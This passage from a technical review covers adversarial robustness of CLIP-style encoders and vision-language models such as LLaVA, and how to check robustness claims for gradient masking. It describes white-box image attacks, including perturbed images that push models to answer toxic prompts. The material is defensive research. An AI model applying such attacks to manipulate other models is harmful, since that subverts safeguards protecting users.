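$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here φ is the encoder in training, φ_Org is a frozen copy of the original, and PGD finds the attacked image z. The clean image is one of the allowed choices of z, so a small loss also guarantees that the new encoder's output on clean images stays close to the original's. The loss needs no labels or text.

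Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that keeping an image's new vector close to its original one preserves CLIP's matching of images with sentences. If the original vector has length 10 and the new one is 0.5 away, the image's cosine similarity to any sentence changes by at most 0.1.

They trained FARE and TeCoA for two epochs on ImageNet with ten-step PGD, which took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. They then put each encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else. These are the CIDEr scores on COCO and the accuracies on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, with attacks at 4/255:

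| Encoder | Training budget | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE's advantage over TeCoA is largest on clean images. At the larger training budget, it leads by 14 CIDEr points and 5 points of answer accuracy on clean images. Under attack, it leads by less than 6 CIDEr points, and its answer accuracy is slightly lower than TeCoA's.

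*Sim-CLIP* (2024) also fine-tunes CLIP's vision encoder without labels. It reports gains over earlier robust encoders of up to 7.6 CIDEr points on COCO at 8/255 and up to 7.0 points of accuracy on question answering. Malik and colleagues retrained Sim-CLIP and FARE for larger input images and found no overall advantage for Sim-CLIP. Under their strongest attack, Sim-CLIP averaged 11.2 CIDEr points and 13.1% accuracy, while FARE averaged 13.0 points and 14.2%, although Sim-CLIP led on two of the four question-answering datasets.

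### Adding captions to the loss

FARE's loss keeps an attacked image near its clean vector but doesn't use any text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, add a second term based on captions. Their method, DAFT, minimises

$$\max\big(s(x', T^-) - s(x', T^+) + m,\; 0\big) + \gamma\,\big\|\phi(x') - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

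where x′ is the attacked image, T⁺ is its own caption, s is cosine similarity, and T⁻ is whichever other caption in the batch is most similar to the attacked image. The margin m is 0.2 and γ is 0.5. If the attacked image has a similarity of 0.28 to its own caption and 0.24 to the wrong one, the first term is 0.24 − 0.28 + 0.2 = 0.16. It reaches zero only when the right caption leads by 0.2. The second term is the FARE loss. PGD searches for the image that raises the whole sum, so the training attack targets the match with the caption as well as the distance from the clean vector.

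Wang and colleagues trained DAFT and the earlier methods on COCO at 4/255, then put each encoder into LLaVA. These are averages over two captioning and four question-answering datasets:

| Encoder | Captions, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Answers, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 64.7 | 26.6 | 20.9 | 12.6 | 43.0% | 26.1% | 21.3% | 16.0% |
| FARE | 82.7 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 18.8 | 48.1% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 15.2% |
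| DAFT | 80.8 | 41.5 | 32.7 | 20.6 | 47.5% | 30.1% | 24.5% | 16.6% |

DAFT beats FARE by about 2 CIDEr points and 1 point of accuracy at every perturbation budget, but trails it by 1.9 CIDEr points and 0.6 points of accuracy on clean images. With 1,000 questions per dataset, a one-point lead could be partly due to chance. Part of the caption gain may also come from both training and testing on COCO. At 2/255, the lead is 3.0 points on COCO and 1.6 on Flickr30k, the other captioning dataset.

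Neither term alone does as well as the two together. At 2/255, the caption term by itself gives 30.1 CIDEr points and 24.2% accuracy, well below FARE. Wang and colleagues also report that replacing captions with class labels lowers the scores to 26.3 CIDEr points and 25.9% accuracy, and take this as evidence that captions are better supervision. But they list the same scores for PMG-AFT, an earlier method based on labels. If the scores are that method's result, other differences between the two losses could explain part of the gap. COCO photographs also tend to show several objects, so a single label describes them poorly.

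The choice of wrong caption seems to matter a lot. When Wang and colleagues used the least similar caption in the batch instead of the most similar one, zero-shot classification accuracy on attacked images fell from 38.9% to 0.2%. They say the encoder soon stops learning from such an easy comparison. This can't be the full explanation if the FARE term was still in the loss, because training with that term alone gives 37.7%.

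### Testing an encoder before building a model around it

Malik and colleagues argue that methods like FARE can only go so far because they must keep CLIP's vectors. They looked for encoders without this restriction among image models that other researchers had already trained adversarially. Retraining LLaVA around every candidate would take a lot of computation, so they first used a simple test. For each candidate encoder φᵣ, they fitted a single linear map W that brings its vectors as close as possible to those of CLIP's encoder φ_c:

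$$\min_W\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,1 - \cos\big(\phi_c(x),\, W\phi_r(x)\big)\,\big]$$

They then used the mapped vectors for zero-shot classification with CLIP's text encoder, under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255. A linear map can rotate and stretch the vectors but can't restore information the encoder has discarded. A high score therefore means that the encoder keeps much of the information CLIP needs to match images with text, even under attack.

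The encoders AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G did best. Both were trained adversarially, first to match images with text on web-scale data and then to classify ImageNet images. Encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet alone, including a ResNet-101 and a large ConvNeXt, did much worse. Robust accuracy on ImageNet, the usual target in architecture comparisons, is therefore a poor guide by itself to how useful an encoder will be in a language model.

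Full retraining supported the test's ranking. With ViT-B/16, one of the encoders trained on ImageNet alone, LLaVA's average caption score was 54.3 on clean images and 7.3 under the strongest attack, both lower than with FARE. The AdvXL encoders did far better than FARE under attack. But Malik and colleagues ran full training with only three of the tested encoders, two of which were closely related. AdvXL's pretraining also used CLIP's text encoder, which gives its vectors an advantage in a test of similarity to CLIP. The test is useful for ruling out weak candidates, but there is little evidence yet that it can rank good ones.

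### Retraining LLaVA around a robust encoder

The main comparison also includes AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder that went through the adversarial image-and-text pretraining but not the ImageNet stage. In the threat model, the attacker perturbs only the image, so the results don't measure robustness to attacks on text.

Malik and colleagues used two white-box attacks. The single attack runs 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, against one correct answer. The stronger ensemble attack uses several correct answers in turn, then attacks the surviving images again with more precise arithmetic. The table gives averages over two captioning and four question-answering datasets, with 500 images from each:

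| Encoder | Captions, clean | Single, 4/255 | Single, 8/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 | Answers, clean | Single, 4/255 | Single, 8/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 14.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 49.4 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 28.0% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 30.9% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 70.7 | 54.7 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 35.3% | 25.8% | 21.3% |
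| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 73.6 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 35.2% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 43.0% | 32.5% | 25.9% |

Under the ensemble attack, AdvXLCLIP-L leads FARE by 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 points of accuracy. It also leads on clean images, by 8.5 CIDEr points and 3.3 points of accuracy. But under the ensemble attack FARE does slightly better on VizWiz, which contains questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. FARE scores 23.9% there and AdvXLCLIP-L scores 23.0%.

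The ImageNet stage seems to do more harm than good for this purpose. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G both went through it and do worse than AdvXLCLIP-L in every column. The gap is especially large on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. AdvXLCLIP-L scores 39.0% on its clean images, while the other two score 21.0% and 22.6%. Training on object classes may have taught those encoders to discard fine detail such as lettering.

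AdvXLCLIP-L also beat FARE on every task when Malik and colleagues put it into OpenFlamingo, which combines images and text differently and uses a different language model. In a targeted attack with 10,000 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255, the attacker could usually make the model with FARE produce a chosen caption, but could rarely do so with AdvXLCLIP-L. That test used only 25 photographs and three target sentences.

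Some language models take the outputs of two vision encoders. Pairing a robust encoder with ordinary CLIP restores clean performance but removes nearly all the robustness. On COCO, under the single attack at 8/255, AdvXL-G scores 75.6 alone and 10.9 when paired with CLIP. As with fusion models, an attacker can concentrate on the more vulnerable part.

### What the comparison can attribute to each cause

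Encoder size doesn't explain the gain over FARE, because AdvXLCLIP-L and FARE use the same architecture, the vision transformer ViT-L/14. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that one architecture is better than another. Malik and colleagues also retrained FARE for larger images to make the comparison fairer. A larger encoder, AdvXLCLIP-H, raised the average caption score under the ensemble attack only from 41.6 to 44.2.

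Retraining the rest of LLaVA doesn't explain it either. The paper's abstract calls FARE and the other baselines "plug-and-play", which suggests that they were inserted into an existing LLaVA, but its main text describes the whole table as the result of standard LLaVA training. This ambiguity matters less because a separate experiment fully retrained the language model with FARE as the encoder. The average scores under the ensemble attack were 13.6 for captions and 13.2% for answers, almost the same as in the main table. Accuracy on VizWiz fell from 23.9% to 12.4%, while the other datasets improved slightly.

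The remaining explanation is the encoder's training, which differs in several ways. FARE fine-tunes ordinary CLIP on attacked ImageNet images for two epochs. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on attacked images from a web-scale dataset throughout its pretraining, with a loss that matches images to text. The gain could come from the amount of adversarial training, the variety of the images or the loss. To separate these, researchers could train an encoder with FARE's loss on AdvXLCLIP-L's data for as long.

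Malik and colleagues draw two stronger conclusions. The first is that staying close to CLIP strictly limits how robust an encoder can be. Their alignment test casts some doubt on this, because the AdvXL encoders kept much of their robustness after a linear map had brought their vectors close to CLIP's. The second is that pretraining on images with text matters more than scale. The encoders trained without text had also seen far less data, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of text from that of scale.

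The practical advice is more reliable than the explanation for it. Developers with the resources to retrain the projection layer and the language model should start from a publicly available encoder with adversarial image-and-text pretraining. Others should use FARE or DAFT, and the choice between those two matters much less.

### Adversarial training of the whole model

A developer can also run adversarial training on LLaVA itself. During instruction tuning, three PGD steps within 4/255 perturb each image to raise the answer loss, and training then updates the projection layer and the language model on the attacked images. The vision encoder stays frozen. Malik and colleagues tried this with ordinary CLIP and with AdvXLCLIP-L:

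| Test | CLIP, before → after | AdvXLCLIP-L, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, clean | 100.3 → 54.8 | 96.1 → 92.1 |
| Captions, single attack at 8/255 | 5.1 → 1.8 | 64.1 → 65.3 |
| Captions, ensemble attack at 8/255 | 1.1 → below 1 | 41.6 → 43.5 |
| Answers, clean | 54.6% → 36.6% | 51.9% → 49.4% |
| Answers, single attack at 8/255 | 12.5% → 5.9% | 32.5% → 34.0% |
| Answers, ensemble attack at 8/255 | 0.0% → below 1% | 25.9% → 30.2% |

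With CLIP as the vision encoder, adversarial training made the model worse on clean images and no better under attack. This is probably because the attack can change CLIP's vectors so much that they no longer describe the image. The language model must then produce the right caption from misleading input. It can lower its loss by relying less on the image, which also makes its captions for clean images worse. The small image classifiers that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD failed in a similar way.

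Malik and colleagues' negative result with CLIP applies only to a frozen encoder. They conclude that robust visual features are a prerequisite for this kind of training, but with the encoder frozen, training couldn't make CLIP's features robust. They didn't report an experiment in which CLIP's encoder was also trained.

Updating the AdvXLCLIP-L encoder during adversarial instruction tuning lowered the caption score under the ensemble attack from 43.5 to 35.1, probably because a short period of training on much less data overwrote some of the robustness from pretraining. Adding adversarial training to the first stage as well changed little, with scores of 42.0 for captions and 30.7% for answers.

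When the model starts from a robust encoder, adversarial training improves performance under the ensemble attack by 1.9 CIDEr points for captioning and 4.3 points of accuracy for question answering, but it lowers clean performance by 4.0 and 2.4 points. Average performance therefore improves only if about two thirds or more of the images are attacked this way for captioning, or a little over a third for question answering. The choice of encoder matters far more than this extra training, so it makes sense to choose the encoder first.

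### Toxic output and poor image quality

An attacker can also perturb an image to make a model comply with a harmful request. Malik and colleagues paired such images with about 1,200 prompts meant to provoke toxic text, and counted the toxic responses with an automatic classifier. The perturbation budgets, from 16/255 to 128/255, were much larger than in the other tests. None of the models was trained against this attack. Compared with ordinary CLIP, AdvXLCLIP-L roughly halved the number of toxic responses at every budget, and adversarial training of the whole model reduced the number slightly further.

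FARE also reduced toxic responses at the smaller budgets, but at the largest budget it produced more than ordinary CLIP. Even the best model gave toxic responses to at least about a sixth of the prompts. The experiment doesn't include the same prompts with unperturbed images, so it is unclear how many of the remaining toxic responses the image attack caused. A robust encoder can make this attack less effective, but using one doesn't train the language model to refuse harmful requests.

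Robustness to adversarial perturbations carries over less well to ordinary problems with image quality. Malik and colleagues measured the share of its COCO caption score that each model lost between the mildest and most severe levels of 15 kinds of image damage. AdvXLCLIP-L usually lost less than FARE, but often more than ordinary CLIP. In fog, CLIP lost 14% of its score, AdvXLCLIP-L 61% and FARE 84%. When contrast was low, CLIP lost 31% and both robust encoders about 95%. Adversarial training may teach an encoder to ignore faint patterns, which would include everything in a low-contrast photograph. A developer whose users upload hazy or badly lit pictures should test a robust encoder on such pictures before replacing CLIP.

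## Checking that a measured gain is real

Since a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, a new loss term can seem to work when it has merely made the test attack search badly, and a real gain may come from more data, a larger network or a lucky run. A reader or trainer should make these checks in order, since a failure early in the list can make the later figures meaningless:

| Check | Failure it detects |
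|---|---|
| 1. Compare the attack with the claimed threat model | The attacker couldn't see the defence, or had to aim for one particular wrong class |
| 2. Run PGD with more steps, other step sizes and many random starts | The attack stopped before it found a harmful perturbation |
| 3. Try one-step and gradient-free attacks, and raise the budget | Gradient masking |
| 4. Put the defence's own penalty into the attacker's loss | The defence works only against attackers who ignore it |
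| 5. Run AutoAttack, and measure accuracy over a range of budgets | A badly tuned attack, or a lead that exists at only one budget |
| 6. Attack every modality, alone and together | An unprotected input |
| 7. Measure accuracy under random noise separately | Resistance to noise mistaken for resistance to attacks |
| 8. Compare clean accuracy with a matching ordinary model | A hidden cost |
| 9. Look at seeds, coefficients, data and network size | A gain with some other cause |

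### How PGD can miss a harmful perturbation

Gradient masking can occur even with a single pixel. Suppose an attacker can change the pixel by up to 0.10 in either direction, and the loss depends on the change δ as follows, with straight lines between the points:

| δ | −0.10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

With two classes, the prediction is wrong when the loss exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, so any change above about 0.07 fools the model. PGD with steps of 0.01, starting from the original image, climbs to the small peak at 0.02 and then moves back and forth around it. The loss never passes 0.35, however many steps PGD takes, so the test counts the image as robust.

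Other searches find the harmful change easily. FGSM reaches it in a single step of 0.10. PGD with steps of 0.06 jumps over the dip, and PGD with small steps succeeds from any random start above 0.05, a region that makes up a quarter of the allowed range. An attacker who ignores gradients and tries ten evenly spaced changes also succeeds.

A penalty can produce such a bump because training computes it only at certain points, such as the training images and the perturbations that the training attack finds. As with the input-gradient penalty, it can be low at those points while the loss is high elsewhere within the budget. A completely flat stretch also stops PGD, since a zero gradient gives it no direction to step in.

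### Signs of gradient masking

If FGSM lowers accuracy more than PGD does at the same budget, PGD's search has failed. Catastrophic overfitting produces the opposite pattern, in which the network resists FGSM but loses accuracy under PGD.

It is also suspicious when a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, because the gradient should help. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested two cheap penalties that Kannan and colleagues had proposed alongside adversarial logit pairing. Clean logit pairing penalises the distance between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, and logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits. Neither trains on attacked images. These are the accuracies on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. SPSA is an attack that estimates the slope from the model's outputs at random nearby points:

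| Training | PGD, 40 steps of 0.01 | SPSA | PGD, 200 steps of 0.2 | The same with 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 44.8% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 54.1% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

SPSA lowers accuracy by about 17 points more than the default PGD on the two penalised networks, and by 2.3 points more on the adversarially trained one. A large gap suggests gradient masking, while a small one can mean that PGD's step size was poor. SPSA still leaves the penalised networks with about 50% accuracy, so a gradient-free attack can reveal masking without measuring its full extent.

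The number of random starts matters because, for some images, only a few starts lead to a harmful perturbation. If one in a thousand does, 100 starts will find a harmful perturbation about 10% of the time, and 10,000 almost always will. But 10,000 starts of 200 steps need two million gradient computations per image. Tuning the step size and the number of steps first takes much less computation, and here it removed about half of the apparent robustness.

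Accuracy should also fall to the level of guessing as the perturbation budget grows. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. If accuracy levels off well above guessing, or rises as the budget grows, the attack is failing. Undefended CLIP's accuracy on food photographs, for example, rose between ε = 1/255 and ε = 8/255.

Another quick test is to change the loss that PGD maximizes. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a CIFAR-10 network trained mainly on the most harmful of several random perturbations. Its accuracy was 33.45% under twenty-step PGD but 0.0% under a twenty-step attack with the C&W loss, which compares logits instead of probabilities.

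### What the first test of logit pairing missed

Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet for adversarial logit pairing, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The best earlier defence they compared it with had 1.5%.

The 27.9% was the lowest accuracy across eight kinds of attack, but none took more than ten steps or used steps larger than 2/255. Ten steps of that size can move a pixel by at most 20/255. The allowed range is 32/255 wide, so an attack that started near one end couldn't reach the other.

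Engstrom and colleagues first ran Kannan and colleagues' released evaluation code with 100 PGD steps instead of the default 20, which cut accuracy significantly. When they ran their own PGD for up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images. When the attacker would accept any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%.

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images. The loss surface was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary network's and lower close to the image. PGD needed more steps but still succeeded, so the penalty had slowed the search without removing the harmful perturbations.

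The original test also used only targeted attacks. Kannan and colleagues chose these because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make the model confuse two similar dog breeds. That is a fair reason to consider targeted attacks more serious, but a defence that resists only targeted attacks is weaker than one that resists both kinds. Kannan and colleagues also trained on targeted attacks, but the min-max objective requires training on the perturbations that maximise the loss, which targeted attacks don't search for.

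The two accuracies come from different networks. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the new result but said their figures came from models they hadn't released. Mosbach and colleagues add that the re-evaluated network was trained to classify only clean images, while Kannan and colleagues mainly recommend training on attacked images as well. The re-evaluation therefore refutes the claim of robustness for the released model but leaves the 27.9% unconfirmed.

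Mosbach and colleagues tested the recommended combination themselves, with tuned PGD and 100 random starts. The results are accuracies under attack, without pairing and then with it:

| Images in the classification loss | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Half clean, half attacked | 7.3% → 10.5% | 9.4% → 13.5% |
| All attacked | 6.7% → 6.4% | 16.3% → 16.5% |

Pairing adds 3 or 4 points when half of the images are clean and essentially nothing when all of them are attacked. Zhang and colleagues later gained about 2 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, from 46.34% to 48.41%, but clean accuracy fell by almost 10 points. Their version pairs probabilities instead of logits. They also list "clean logit pairing" at 49.05%, but their formula for it compares clean images with attacked copies, so it isn't the method that collapsed on MNIST.

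### Adapting the attack to the penalty

An attacker who knows about a penalty can search for perturbations that keep it low. Raju and Lipasti (2019) did this in *BlurNet*, using a traffic-sign classifier and an attack that adds stickers to stop signs. The stickers cause sharp spikes in the outputs of the network's first layer, so the defence penalises spikes during training. One penalty measures what is left after subtracting a moving average from the outputs. Another, total variation, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring values. It is 10 for the row 1, 1, 6, 1, 1 and 0 for a row of equal values.

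For the adapted attack, Raju and Lipasti added the same penalty to the attacker's loss, so the search favoured stickers that fool the classifier without causing spikes. The table gives the attack's success rate on 40 images, for whichever wrong class was easiest to reach:

| Penalty in training | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | – |
| Moving average | 10% | 47.5% |
| Total variation, coefficient 10⁻⁴ | 17.5% | 20% |
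| Total variation, coefficient 10⁻⁵ | 30% | 25% |

The moving-average penalty looked best until the adapted attack raised the attack success rate by 37.5 points according to the paper's tables (nearly 30 according to its text). With the larger total-variation coefficient, the rise was 2.5 points, equivalent to one image.

Raju and Lipasti's claim that total variation is the truly robust choice is too strong. With the smaller coefficient, the adapted attack did worse than the ordinary one. Against the network with the larger coefficient, it made changes only about a fifth as large as before, and a less restrained version might succeed more often. A tester should therefore count an image as robust only if both attacks fail on it. Even then, the result applies only to stickers. When PGD could change any pixel by up to 8/255, it succeeded every time against all of these defences.

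### AutoAttack and minimum-norm ensembles

AutoAttack combines three gradient-based attacks with a gradient-free one, Square. The gradient-based attacks are two versions of APGD with different losses, and FAB, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. AutoAttack doesn't adapt to a particular defence, tests one perturbation budget at a time, and doesn't estimate how many more adversarial examples a better search would find. It also doesn't cover the ℓ0 norm, which limits how many values an attacker may change but not by how much.

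*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake on each image. A single set of attacks gives the accuracy at every perturbation budget ε, because accuracy is the share of images for which the smallest perturbation found is larger than ε. For example, if the sizes for five images are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1, where 0 means that the model is wrong without an attack, accuracy is 60% at ε = 0.3, 40% at 0.5 and 20% at 1.0.

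To build their ensembles, they started with seven attacks and repeatedly gave more computation to whichever one improved the results most for its cost. They chose the mixture using 17 robust networks and tested it on 13 others. These are the results at AutoAttack's usual budgets, with 12,000 forward and backward passes per image:

| Norm | Mean accuracy compared with AutoAttack | Networks on which the ensemble is at least as strong |
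|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.6 points lower | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 1.5 points lower | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.2 points higher | 5 of 13 |

For one ImageNet network, accuracy under ℓ2 attacks was 20.3% with AutoAttack and 15.5% with another attack. For ℓ∞ attacks, which most published comparisons use, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger at the usual budget.

The ranking of defences can also depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places. Some of these moves may reflect tiny differences in accuracy, since every defence approaches zero at large budgets. Changing the norm has a clearer effect. The network with the best overall ℓ∞ result on CIFAR-10 had 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack's ℓ∞ attack and 9.1% under its ℓ1 attack.

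All the attacks in the new ensembles follow gradients, so gradient masking can make them fail too. If computing time allows, testers should run both ensembles and count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both.

### Testing a model with several modalities

A model that takes several kinds of input needs at least four tests:

- Attack each modality alone, with gradients computed through the whole model. A large drop reveals an unprotected input. If accuracy doesn't drop at all, the model may have stopped using that input, so compare it with a model that never had it.
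- Attack all modalities together, since a defence may rely on at least one clean input.
- Change the actual pixels, sound or words as well as the encoded features, since one VARMAT network did well under feature-space attacks but badly under input-space ones.
- Divide the budget unequally, and include a test that spends all of it on the weakest modality. An equal split can hide how vulnerable that modality is.

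Comparing these results can also reveal a weak joint attack. As with the joint attack on CLIP, accuracy under a good joint attack can't exceed the lowest accuracy under a single-modality attack. If a model has 70% accuracy under an image attack, 75% under a text attack and 72% under a joint attack, the joint search was poor. If the image and text attacks never succeed on the same example, union accuracy is only 45%, even without a better joint search.

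### Random noise is a different test

A model can resist almost all small changes and still fail against an attacker. If one allowed perturbation in 10,000 is harmful, 100 random draws have about a 1% chance of including one, but an attacker can follow the gradient to it. Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness in 229 networks. These are three of their ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10:

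| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| With PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The noise columns give the average chance that a correctly classified image stays correct. The networks trained with noise and with PGD differ by half a point at the smaller noise level, but by 46 points under AutoAttack. Robustness to random noise is therefore not evidence of robustness to attacks.

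Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually provides resistance to noise "for free". Their measure leaves out images that the network misclassifies without noise, which favours networks with low clean accuracy. Multiplying this measure by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly both with and without noise. At a noise level of 0.03, this share is about 93% for the network trained with noise and 84% for the one trained with PGD. At 0.12, the shares are about 66% and 80% respectively. Training with noise is therefore the better choice for a developer who expects only mild noise and no attacker, and it took 3 seconds per epoch, compared with 30 for PGD.

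### The clean accuracy that robust models give up

Papers on robust training usually compare a new model with earlier robust ones, so readers can't see how much clean accuracy all of them have lost. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary models. The gaps below are average differences in clean accuracy from an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture, with the number of comparisons in brackets:

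| Dataset and budget | All matches | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −7.6 points (96) | −7.9 points (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | −3.5 points (20) | −4.0 points (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −17.5 points (38) | −14.0 points (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | −8.5 points (30) | −8.5 points (30) |

Of the 184 matches, 94 are approximate. For example, Bunzel found no published ordinary accuracy for WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10, so he used that of WRN-40-8, a shallower and narrower network. Approximate matching matters most on CIFAR-100, where keeping only exact matches shrinks the gap by 3.5 points but leaves just ten models. Even exact matches can differ in training recipe and data. About a quarter of the robust models in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ group used extra data, which may make the accuracy lost to robust training look smaller than it is.

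The accuracy that robust models lose on unaltered inputs is easier to judge alongside the accuracy they gain under attack. Their mean accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.4% in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ group, 46.7% on ImageNet and 32.1% on CIFAR-100. If an ordinary model gets every attacked input wrong and all errors are equally bad, the average robust model is the better choice when attackers alter more than about 12% of inputs on CIFAR-10, 15% on ImageNet and 35% on CIFAR-100. A developer can get a more reliable threshold by training an ordinary version of the same network on the same data.

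### Reading a results table

Suppose a paper claims that its new penalty improves robustness by "up to 10.5 points" on CIFAR-10. Here are its invented results, where λ is the penalty's coefficient. The baseline's AutoAttack figure is a mean with a standard deviation:

| Training | Parameters | Generated images | Runs | Clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11M | none | 3 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 46.0% ± 0.4 |
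| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | 11M | none | 1 | 82.1% | 52.9% | 46.9% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 11M | none | 1 | 81.0% | 55.5% | 46.3% |
| Penalty, λ = 2 | 11M | none | 1 | 77.5% | 58.0% | 44.8% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | 37M | 1 million | 1 | 87.5% | 60.5% | 55.0% |

The 10.5-point gain is the difference between the best and worst cells in the PGD column. Those two networks differ in size and training data as well as in the penalty, so comparing them can't isolate the penalty's effect. Peng and colleagues' wide network gained 13 points from a million generated images and longer training, without any new penalty. The paper needs a 37M baseline trained on the same generated images.

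The fair comparison is between the baseline and the 11M network with λ = 0.5, where the gain under AutoAttack is 0.9 points. That penalised network was picked as the best of three runs, one for each value of λ. If the penalty did nothing, the best of three runs would still beat the baseline's average by about 0.3 points, given a standard deviation of 0.4. The remaining 0.6 points could easily be chance too. Choosing λ on held-out images and then training both networks with several new seeds would test this.

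The PGD column also looks suspicious. As λ rises from 0.5 to 2, accuracy under PGD rises by 5.1 points while accuracy under AutoAttack falls by 2.1. The gap between the two accuracies grows from 4 points for the baseline to 13.2, which suggests that the penalty is masking gradients. If so, the AutoAttack figures may also be too high, and an attack adapted to the penalty should be run before any more training.

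Even if the 0.9-point gain is real, it comes with a 0.9-point loss of clean accuracy. If all errors are equally bad, the penalty is worth using only when attackers alter more than half of the inputs.
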